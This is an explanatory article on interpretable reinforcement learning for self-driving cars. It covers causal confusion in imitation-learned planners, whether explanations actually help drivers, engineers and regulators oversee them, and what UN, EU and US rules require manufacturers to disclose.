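# Interpretable reinforcement learning in self-driving cars and human-supervised systems: what transparency is for and whether it improves oversight

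## How a learned driving policy decides, and who oversees it

Interpretable reinforcement learning is a field of machine learning research that aims to make the decisions of trained systems understandable to people. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible over time. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. In a self-driving car, the policy is usually a large neural network inside the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Engineers don't write this rule and can't simply read it from the network's millions of numerical weights. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) judged RL with deep networks not yet mature enough for high-stakes uses such as driving, where people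 need to inspect a policy before it is deployed.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, trace the move in driving software from chains of separate modules to end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path, and lately to vision-language-action models, which add a language model's reasoning about the scene. People still supervise, correct and investigate these cars, and those who call for transparency assume that explanations help them do so. For an explanation to help, it has to give the real reasons for the decision, the person has to understand it in the time available, and that understanding has to change what the person does.

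### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually formalise RL as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to driving. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's speed and the positions of other road users. An action, a, is something the policy can choose, such as a manoeuvre. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, and a reward function returns a number for the step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the future depends only on the current state. Real cars never observe the full state (a van can hide a person, for example), so researchers extend the framework to policies that act on partial observations.

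To compare actions, it helps to know the action value, Q(s, a): the total future reward a system expects if it takes action a now and acts well afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E is an average over everything that may happen next, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

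An invented example shows the idea at work. A car drives along a city street towards a parked van, and the van hides a crosswalk. The policy can keep its speed, slow or stop. Its engineers built the reward from three parts, so each action value splits into three as well:

| Action | Safety | Progress | Comfort | Total action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −6 | +5 | 0 | −1 |
| Slow | −1 | +3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
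| Stop | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The −6 reflects a small chance of a very heavy penalty, because someone may step out from behind the van. Stopping removes that risk but delays the car and jolts the passengers. Slowing has the highest total, so the policy slows. The columns can be added because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, provided all three are calculated for the same driving afterwards.

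Q-learning, a classic RL method, arrives at such numbers by correcting its estimates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. It equals the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error to correct. Suppose that early in training the estimate for slowing near the van is 1.0, slowing brings a reward of −0.5, and the best next action has a value of 3. With γ at 0.9, the error is −0.5 + 2.7 − 1.0 = 1.2, and with α at 0.1, the estimate rises to 1.12.

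Many driving policies choose actions differently. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network directly to make actions that brought high reward more likely. Actor-critic methods pair such a policy with a second network, the critic, which estimates values during training. The car may therefore have no table like the one above when it is on the road. A breakdown into safety, progress and comfort exists only if engineers build one in.

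### How planners learn in practice

Most planners learn first from people. In imitation learning, the network receives recorded situations, and training adjusts it to minimize the average difference between its planned paths and those that expert drivers took (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). *DriveMLP* (2026) calls imitation the dominant method in practice and names two basic weaknesses. One is distribution shift, in which a small error carries the car into a situation that the recordings do not contain, where the next error is larger. The other is causal confusion, in which the network learns from a coincidence in the data instead of the cause. *DriveMLP* cites a loss of nearly 10 percentage points in driving performance when a planner received additional data about the car's own motion, which should have helped. If the recorded drivers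 on the van's street mostly slowed when a car ahead of them braked, a network could learn to respond to brake lights and ignore the hidden crosswalk, and on most days nobody would notice the difference.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses human driving as evidence of drivers' goals. It searches for a reward function under which the recorded driving is close to optimal, and RL can then train a policy on that reward. A common version assumes that people choose a path with a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the path's total reward. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, drivers who slow beside the van may want to avoid hitting pedestrians or damaging their wing mirrors. The learned reward models that Yang and colleagues survey also use other signals, including human preferences between pairs of paths and EEG recordings of brain activity. One system, IRL-VLA,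 learns its reward model from benchmark scores.

RL itself usually happens in simulation, where crashes hurt no one. Simulation is closed-loop when the car's actions change what it encounters next. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that using RL well requires simulated traffic that reacts to the car, so replaying recorded traffic is not enough. But *DriveMLP* trained a small planner by RL among vehicles that only replayed their recorded paths, and still found it much more robust to disturbed actions than leading imitation planners. Part of the benefit may come simply from letting the policy experience the consequences of its own mistakes.

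*AXE* (2026), a report on an entry to a simulated driving challenge, shows that the RL stage can be small. The team froze an imitation policy of 48.3 million parameters, then trained 0.54 million added parameters and a critic on 1,761 simulated scenes, using a penalty to keep the new policy close to the old one. The planner picks from 8,192 stored paths, so it cannot make a tight U-turn. Its training labels left out the state of traffic lights, so it can drive through a red one. Its selection criteria don't include ride comfort.

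*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) measured what the two stages contribute. A released driving model succeeded in 82.2% of closed-loop tests. Training it to imitate driving from the target setting and then applying RL raised that to 95.2%. The same RL without the imitation step reached only 84.8%, with a stall rate of 14.1%. RL with a reward that scored each planned path without simulating its consequences, also without the imitation step, reached 62.6%. The paper attributes that reward's poor performance to a small offset in the planned path, which the car repeated each time it replanned.

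Results like these come mostly from simulators. Yang and colleagues found that tests on real cars are scarce and hard to compare. They also found that researchers usually tune the weights between safety, progress and comfort by hand, and that a combined score can rise because the policy exploits its easiest component. In the van example, tripling the weight on progress alone would give keeping speed a total of 9 and slowing 7.5, so the car would drive past the hidden crosswalk at full speed. The decision switches from slowing to keeping speed when the original weight is multiplied by about 2.25.

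Several companies say they use RL in software now on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in which its driver receives rewards and penalties in simulation, while a separate AI model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. Tesla told European regulators that its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) network learns to imitate good human driving, but its training also includes RL. In April, Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reported an upgraded RL stage. The full release notes, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, mention harder RL examples and added rewards for "proactive safety" to improve the handling of small animals. In China, Momenta (2026) claims mass production of an RL-trained driver-assistance model, R6, and S&P Global's *Auto China 2026* (2026)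 reported the production debut of its successor, R7. NVIDIA's *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles* also describes learning from data and then refining with RL. These are the companies' own accounts. Tesla's notes and Momenta's announcement give no reward weights, so outsiders cannot tell how their policies balance competing goals.

### The people who oversee the car

Oversight is a person's ability to notice that a system is wrong and to stop, correct or report it in time. How much of it falls to the person at the wheel depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels:

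- **Level 0:** the driver does all the sustained driving; the car may warn or briefly assist.
- **Level 1:** the system controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the system controls both, and the driver watches the road throughout.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver takes over when it issues a request.
- **Level 4:** within its set conditions the system can also bring the car to a safe state without help.
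- **Level 5:** the system can drive wherever a human driver could.

The levels divide responsibility rather than rank skill, as Tesla stresses in *Article 39*, its evidence for a European exemption. Tesla's system handles city junctions but remains Level 2. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reported in November that drivers must still watch the road at all times. Waymo's driverless taxis operate at Level 4.

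Seven kinds of overseer matter here, and the time each has differs enormously. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Person | What they must decide | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | Whether the car is making a mistake, and whether to brake or steer | A second or a few |
| Fallback driver (Level 3) | What is happening on the road, and how to resume control after a request | Several seconds |
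| Test safety driver in a prototype | Whether to let a doubtful manoeuvre continue | A second or a few |
| Remote assistant | What a hesitating driverless car should do next | Seconds to minutes |
| Engineer | What caused a fault, and what to change in training | Hours to weeks |
| Regulator | Whether to approve, restrict or recall a system | Weeks to years |
| Crash investigator | What the system perceived and did, and why | Months or longer |

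A remote assistant works outside the vehicle and usually advises it, but in some fleets can briefly drive it. Passengers also receive explanations, but they usually can't intervene except by asking the car to pull over, so an explanation may calm them without making anyone safer.

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second. If the hidden crosswalk is 28 metres ahead and the policy wrongly keeps its speed, the supervising driver has less than two seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and step on the brake. Carmakers use driver monitoring to enforce attention. Tesla found that its system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, and interprets this as a sign that drivers were attentive. The figure doesn't show whether those drivers would have recognised a bad lane change.

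### Transparency, interpretability and faithfulness

Transparency is the availability of information about a system to someone who needs it for a particular purpose. The table of action values would help an engineer find out why the car slowed, but it would be useless to a driver with only two seconds. Tesla's Reality View, a generated video of the car's surroundings introduced in version 15, shows the driver where the car plans to turn and park, using arrows and pins, but not the reasons for the plan.

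A policy is interpretable if a person can read and follow the policy itself. Suppose the car near the van ran on a written rule to halve its speed whenever a parked vehicle hides a crosswalk. Anyone who read the rule would see what makes the car slow down. The table of action values is only partly interpretable. Anyone can follow the comparison of totals, but if a deep network produced the −6, the reasons for that number remain hidden. Glanois and colleagues account for such partial cases by treating inputs, models of the environment and decision-making as separate places where interpretability can exist. The concept-wrapper network, a planner design that researchers tried on a real car, also makes part of its computation readable by using concepts with human names.

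A post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation comes from a separate method that accounts for a decision while the policy itself stays opaque. In this case, the car near the van uses an end-to-end network that outputs only a slower path. A second program analyses the network and displays "Slowing: van hides crosswalk". Marketing blurs the distinction between explaining a decision and making the policy interpretable. NVIDIA advertises "interpretable driving decisions" from models that reason in words, although giving a readable reason does not make the underlying network interpretable.

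Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision. Suppose the network had learned from its recordings to slow for brake lights, and a car ahead happened to be braking. The displayed message would then be right that there was a crosswalk but wrong that the car slowed because of it. An engineer could discover this by rerunning the scene in simulation, once without the crosswalk and once without the brake lights, and checking which change makes the car keep its speed. The supervising driver cannot run that test. After reading the message, the driver would expect the car to slow at the next hidden crosswalk, but it would not slow there if the road were empty.

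## The argument that driving software should explain itself

A driver who trusts a false message about the crosswalk is worse prepared than one who saw no message. The fact that people ask for explanations is therefore not enough to justify providing them. The full argument has five premises, each of which could be wrong.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. A learned policy can fail in ways that its outward behaviour does not reveal. | Policies that do well in ordinary driving and standard tests also handle rare hazards. |
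| 2. An explanation can be faithful. | Whatever the method, taking away the cause that the explanation names leaves the car's action unchanged. |
| 3. Overseers understand the explanation. | People who have read it answer questions about the car's reasons no better than people who haven't. |
| 4. Understanding lets them predict the car better. | People who understand it do no better at forecasting what the car will do in new situations. |
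| 5. Better prediction yields better intervention or correction. | People who forecast the car well still step in too late or at the wrong moments, and engineers who do so repair no more faults. |

The conclusion that transparency makes driving safer follows only if a single explanation satisfies premises 2 to 5. It isn't enough to have a faithful engineer's analysis of the network and a clear sentence on the dashboard, because the analysis may be unreadable at the wheel and the sentence may be false. The benefit also has to outweigh the drawbacks, such as the time a driver spends reading instead of watching the road.

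Premises 3 to 5 need experiments with people. Premise 1 concerns the machine alone, and researchers have tested it directly.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example of causal confusion, in which a network learns a correlation instead of a cause. Two networks learn from the same human driving. One receives only the view through the windscreen, while the other also receives the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network learns to brake when the light is on. It drives badly on the road because the light comes on only after something else has made the car brake.

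A hypothetical example shows why training favours such a rule. Suppose an hour of recordings contains 36,000 frames, ten per second, and the driver brakes 100 times for three seconds each. The light lags the pedal by one frame. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on disagrees with the driver in two frames each time, the first frame of braking and the one after the last. That makes 200 errors, so the policy matches the driver 99.4% of the time. Yet it would never start to brake if it controlled a moving car, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

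In those recordings the light is on in 3,000 frames, and the driver is braking in 2,900 of them:

P(brake | light on) ≈ 97%

Now suppose that someone switches the light on by hand at random moments. The driver ignores it and brakes as often as usual, in about 8% of frames:

P(brake | do(light on)) ≈ 8%

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the light regardless of what normally causes it. Ordinary imitation learns the 97% figure, a correlation that no longer helps once the policy drives, because its own actions then determine when the light comes on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of the driver braking and the light turning on.

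Extra inputs can make this worse by giving the network more coincidences to exploit. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one policy received the car's past positions and another did not. The policy with the history predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The spread around those averages was wide, but they found the same pattern in simpler tasks. When they printed the player's previous action on the screen of the game Pong, the network predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this tendency to repeat the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion.

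Training on more hours of driving can also make a policy worse, because most of the extra hours repeat common situations. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. In most scenarios, the policies trained on 10 hours did best. A car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still in the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. As a result, some cars stopped and never set off again. The share of test drives that failed this way grew with the amount of data.

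All 100 of those hours came from one small simulated town, so the decline may be weak evidence about a large commercial fleet. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that closed-loop driving improves as models and data grow. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that closed-loop safety improved quickly at first, but that the mix of situations then seemed to matter more than the number of hours. So more data usually helps on average, but it doesn't reliably remove a shortcut that works on most of the data.

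Reinforcement learning (RL) addresses the problem more directly. A policy that waits for its own brake light will crash in simulation and lose reward. De Haan and colleagues also used reward to correct the problem. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, let it act with different subsets visible, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that policies trained by RL had much lower collision rates than imitators. RL protects only against hazards that the simulator contains and the reward penalises.

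### How good test scores hide the problem

Researchers score many planners with open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with the path a human driver took and never let the plan move the car. The brake-light policy does very well in such a test because the recorded human keeps braking on time, so the light keeps coming on when the policy should brake. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes low open-loop error combined with poor driving as typical of causally confused policies.

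*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that a planner can closely match human driving in nuScenes, a widely used collection of real driving data, without seeing the road. Driving straight ahead makes up 73.9% of the data. A small network given only the car's own motion and a route command missed the human path by 0.35 metres on average, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a planner with cameras. Blanking VAD's cameras barely affected its plans, whereas setting its speed input to 100 metres per second produced absurd ones. A new measure, the share of plans that ran into a kerb, did separate the planners, with 2.93% for the network without cameras and 1.59% for UniAD, another camera-based planner.

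Newer models still have this problem. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the camera image from one such model. Its open-loop error rose by only 7.1%, while its safety score in interactive simulation fell by 14.6%. The simulated scenarios were deliberately dangerous, and the model collided in 76.6% of them even with the image, so there was limited room for it to get worse.

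The most detailed test so far is of Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (*Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, 2026) first gave it 273 moments from real recordings with a stationary object ahead, usually a car parked at the kerb, and 2.5% of its planned paths ran into the object. In simulated scenes they built with an obstacle in the car's own lane, 58.1% did. In interactive simulation, the model hit a stopped vehicle in 13 of 24 scenes where it had to brake.

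Cercola and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell from the network's visual data, almost without error, whether an obstacle was there, so the information had reached the network. But the network planned mostly from the car's recent motion. Removing that input changed the planned speed and distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

All of these hazards were simulated, so 58.1% is not an estimate of crashes on the road. The experiment still supports a limited form of premise 1, that ordinary driving and standard scores can conceal a serious failure. It doesn't show that a failure can escape every behavioural test, since a well-designed test found this one. Examining the software's internals mattered for the diagnosis, because an engineer who saw only the collisions might have spent months improving obstacle detection, which already worked.

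Improved behaviour can also mislead. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained models to consider, before choosing an action, what would have prevented an accident. One model became more cautious overall: when it should have stopped, its correct decisions rose from 21.7% to 45.7%, but when it should have kept its speed, they fell from 59.3% to 45.1%. Hiding the object that caused an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one.

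### What an explanation is for

People want explanations of driving software for several purposes. Suppose the policy that slows near the van is actually responding to brake lights, and one day, on an otherwise empty road, it keeps its speed and hits a pedestrian on the hidden crosswalk.

| Purpose | Explanation that would serve it |
|---|---|
| Anticipating failure | A warning, before the trip, that the car may not slow for hidden crosswalks when no other car is braking |
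| Finding faults | Reruns showing that the plan changes with the brake lights and not with the crosswalk |
| Assigning responsibility | A timed record of what the sensors detected, what the car planned, what warnings it gave and who was in control |
| Reassuring passengers | A short message during the ride, such as "Slowing for a crosswalk" |
| Public legitimacy | A published account of how the maker weighs safety against progress, with crash figures that outsiders can check |

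An engineer can use the reruns to decide what to retrain, but a court can't use them to determine whether the driver had time to react. The timed record may settle that question, whether or not the law requires keeping it, but it won't show why the network ignored the crosswalk. The passenger's message is the most troublesome of the five because it calms people equally well when it is false. In *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025) similarly complain that explanations written by language models describe the situation without giving engineers anything useful for debugging.

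The five-premise argument supports transparency only as a way to anticipate failures and find faults. A society might also demand records and published figures for the sake of fairness, even if they never prevented a crash. That would be a good but separate reason for transparency. Evidence that passengers feel reassured supports neither reason.

### Objections and replies

Human drivers can't faithfully explain themselves either. Someone who slowed near the van may offer a sensible reason that played no part in the decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence of this kind and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a suggestion that people do this because they wrongly believe they understand how other people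 decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. Hill argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are similar from person to person, and are comparatively safe, while those of AI systems vary with their data and goals and change quickly. Hill is concerned with discrimination and existential risk, but driving software can vary in this way too. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. One crashed into other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop for no reason. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations. Hill's argument is persuasive for software that can change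 overnight, though human drivers are hardly uniform or safe when drunk or tired. The comparison with people concerns what standard is fair, not whether an explanation helps a supervising driver brake sooner.

A more practical objection is that measured safety outcomes are enough. If a fleet crashes less often than human drivers, its passengers are safer whether or not anyone can explain its decisions. This is a strong argument for a regulator deciding whether to allow a driverless service, but it weakens when hazards are rare and software changes often. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles and each software version drives ten million miles, each version meets that situation about ten times. Even if a version never crashes in those encounters, its true failure rate there could be as high as 26%, because a policy that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing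 ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of moments in nuScenes when a moving car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. Outcomes for supervised cars also measure the car and its driver together, so a good record may reflect drivers who kept catching the same mistake.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, supports transparency but disputes premise 2 because she thinks after-the-fact explanations can't provide it. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. Even a perfect match in outputs would not show that the model produces them in the same way. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American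 courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that it may instead have used age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Similarly, "slows near crosswalks" could match the behavior of a driving policy that actually responds to brake lights.

Rudin recommends using only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes an exception for cases where a black box is "absolutely necessary". The argument against explanations is strongest when an explanation is meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower claim, such as "without the crosswalk, the car would have kept its speed", can be true of one decision without reproducing the network, and an engineer can check it by rerunning the scene with the crosswalk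 removed. Rudin's experience is also mostly with health, justice, finance and energy, where the data, unlike camera images, are often meaningful quantities such as age or number of past offences. Bellone and colleagues think a fully readable driving system is probably impractical and propose readable rules for decisions such as lane changes, with opaque networks still detecting objects. In such a car, a person could understand the rule for slowing at crosswalks but not why the car failed to detect one.

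Finally, making driving software explainable may make it perform worse. Bellone and colleagues think that simple rules and decision trees may miss the subtleties of traffic. Rudin calls the general trade-off between interpretability and performance a myth. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. Her evidence doesn't settle the question for driving, where any loss from using a readable policy has to be measured. Explaining an unchanged policy after the fact avoids that loss, but the explanation may not reflect how the policy works. Understanding a fault can also improve performance. After diagnosing a fault in Alpamayo, Cercola and colleagues steered its planning with the obstacle's exact position, without retraining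 the network, and collisions in the 24 braking scenes fell from 13 to none. The car still needs a reliable way to obtain that position and to decide when to use it.

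## What the rules require manufacturers to disclose

The manufacturer's engineers can rerun the scene near the van with the crosswalk removed. A regulator, a crash investigator or an injured pedestrian can't do this without the software and the recordings, so they depend on what the manufacturer chooses to share or is legally required to disclose. Most vehicle law requires evidence that the system as a whole is safe, but very little of it requires the reason for a single manoeuvre.

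| Rules | What the manufacturer must disclose | To whom | Duty to explain single decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving (2026) | A safety case, test evidence, recorded data and incident reports | Approval authorities or assessors; users get status signals | No general duty |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A description of the system, its safety concept, test results and data from use | Approval authorities and the technical services that test for them | No general duty |
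| EU AI Act | Very little directly, because separate vehicle law covers cars | Not applicable | None for driving decisions |
| US crash-reporting order | Facts about crashes | The federal road safety agency, which publishes most of them | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety information, before and after authorisation | Government and its inspectors | None so far; detailed rules are still to come |

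### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree technical standards, adopted two closely related regulations on automated driving. They differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, probably including the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, such as the United States, China and Canada, may choose to adopt into national law. Both cover only systems that do all the driving under set conditions, so they exclude Level 2 driver assistance.

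Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected this about a month after the vote.

The main disclosure is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer must show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the January draft, describes the safety case as a set of claims supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The authority can examine this evidence and demand demonstrations or more tests. The draft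 does not set numerical thresholds or prescribe a technology. Under wording proposed for the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits.

The manufacturer of the car near the van might claim that the car slows whenever a parked vehicle hides a crosswalk. A thousand simulated runs with another car braking ahead would seem to support this, but the policy that responds to brake lights would pass them all. A few dozen runs without the other car would show that this policy doesn't slow for the hidden crosswalk. The authority may ask for those runs, but Sidley's account doesn't say it must, so a lot depends on whether its staff think to ask.

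Manufacturers must also operate a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks, from development until long after sale. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. Audits can show how a company handles known faults, but they reveal little about a shortcut that nobody there has noticed.

Recordings are likely to matter most after a crash. The car must store safety-related data, protect it from tampering and make it retrievable through an electronic interface in standard formats. The manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it. A proposal from May, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If the car near the van hit someone, those images would show the van, the pedestrian and the otherwise empty road, but not that the network's plan depended on brake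 lights. An investigator who also had the software could add a braking car to the recorded scene and see whether the plan changed.

Once the cars are in use, manufacturers must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Manufacturers must disclose much less to users. The car must immediately show whether an attempt to switch on the automation has succeeded. According to working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council also want the car to report promptly when it abandons a handover to the driver, perhaps because the driver isn't paying attention, and to give the reason. This proposal comes closest to a duty to explain a single decision, but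 it concerns who is in control rather than how the car drives.

Governments already doubt that these rules are enough for end-to-end networks. In October Japan raised concerns that outsiders can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the root cause of an accident. It proposed discussing whether these systems need separate requirements. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's procedures for data, training, testing and updates, without product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each model update. This would save time, but a well-run update process doesn't guarantee that the updated network behaves like the old one. Codevilla and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could produce a network with different faults. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver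 its draft amendments.

The British government has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and vice versa. It has also noted that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker if authorities approved a driving system separately from the car, as they do with tyres and lights.

### How Europe works around opacity

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in a car park. The Commission amended it in March 2026. In the original text, the Commission defined unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar conditions. It also acknowledged that automated driving is too complex to assess through performance tests alone, so manufacturers must submit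 extensive documentation.

Manufacturers must disclose the sensors, the main functions, an outline of the software architecture, the response to failures and the choice of test scenarios. For the automated driving system (ADS), they must also disclose the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". The maker of an end-to-end planner could presumably do this by describing its network and training, but even a truthful description would not reveal the brake-light shortcut. The documents go to the approval authority, so they don't help passengers or pedestrians.

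*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) treats the regulation as a response to opacity. The sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three forms of opacity: companies keep algorithms secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning can be hard to follow even for those who can. Eriksson extends these to behaviour that emerges only when a car interacts with an open environment. In this account, European regulators work around opacity by limiting where the car may drive, testing its overall behaviour in chosen scenarios, and monitoring it after sale.

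Limiting where the cars can drive can help a great deal. In a few mapped streets, engineers could list every crosswalk that a parked van might hide and test each one. Scenario testing helps if the scenarios include a hidden crosswalk with no other car braking. Monitoring after sale catches some of the failures that these two methods miss, but only after exposing the public to them. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty and that the public become subjects in a continuing experiment. New human drivers also finish learning on public roads, but a faulty policy can affect a whole fleet rather than one driver.

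### What the AI Act does and does not cover

Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the EU AI Act among the laws behind Europe's rules for self-driving cars. Three of its articles often come up in arguments about explainable driving. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the people or organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, resisting overreliance and stopping them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

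None of these applies directly to a carmaker's driving software. The software can count as high-risk when it is a safety component that needs outside approval. But Article 2(2) of the Act exempts products from most of the high-risk duties if they are covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include vehicle type-approval law. Article 86 covers only decisions that someone makes using systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and it leaves out the Annex III category that includes road traffic management. An injured pedestrian therefore can't use it to make a manufacturer explain why the car didn't brake.

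Articles 13 and 14 may still affect cars indirectly. Article 109 requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. These include rules made under the same power as Regulation 2022/1426, so a future version of that regulation could include transparency and oversight duties. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates alone don't make those articles directly binding on carmakers.

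### American crash reports and the Cruise case

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before selling a driving system. Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026. The responsible federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sought views on the draft UN template in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, but Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the template into law. NHTSA is also collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases and data recording.

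The main binding disclosure is required after a crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, applies to both driverless systems and Level 2 assistance. A crash may have to be reported if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the June 2025 version, companies report the most serious crashes within five days. They give the location, conditions, injuries and a written account of the crash, but they don't have to explain why the policy produced the path the car took. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written account and the software version confidential.

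A crash in San Francisco shows how disclosure can fail even when a company has the facts. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about six metres. The engineering firm Exponent later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which caused the taxi to try to pull over.

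Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, they planned to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and the Cruise staff didn't mention it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

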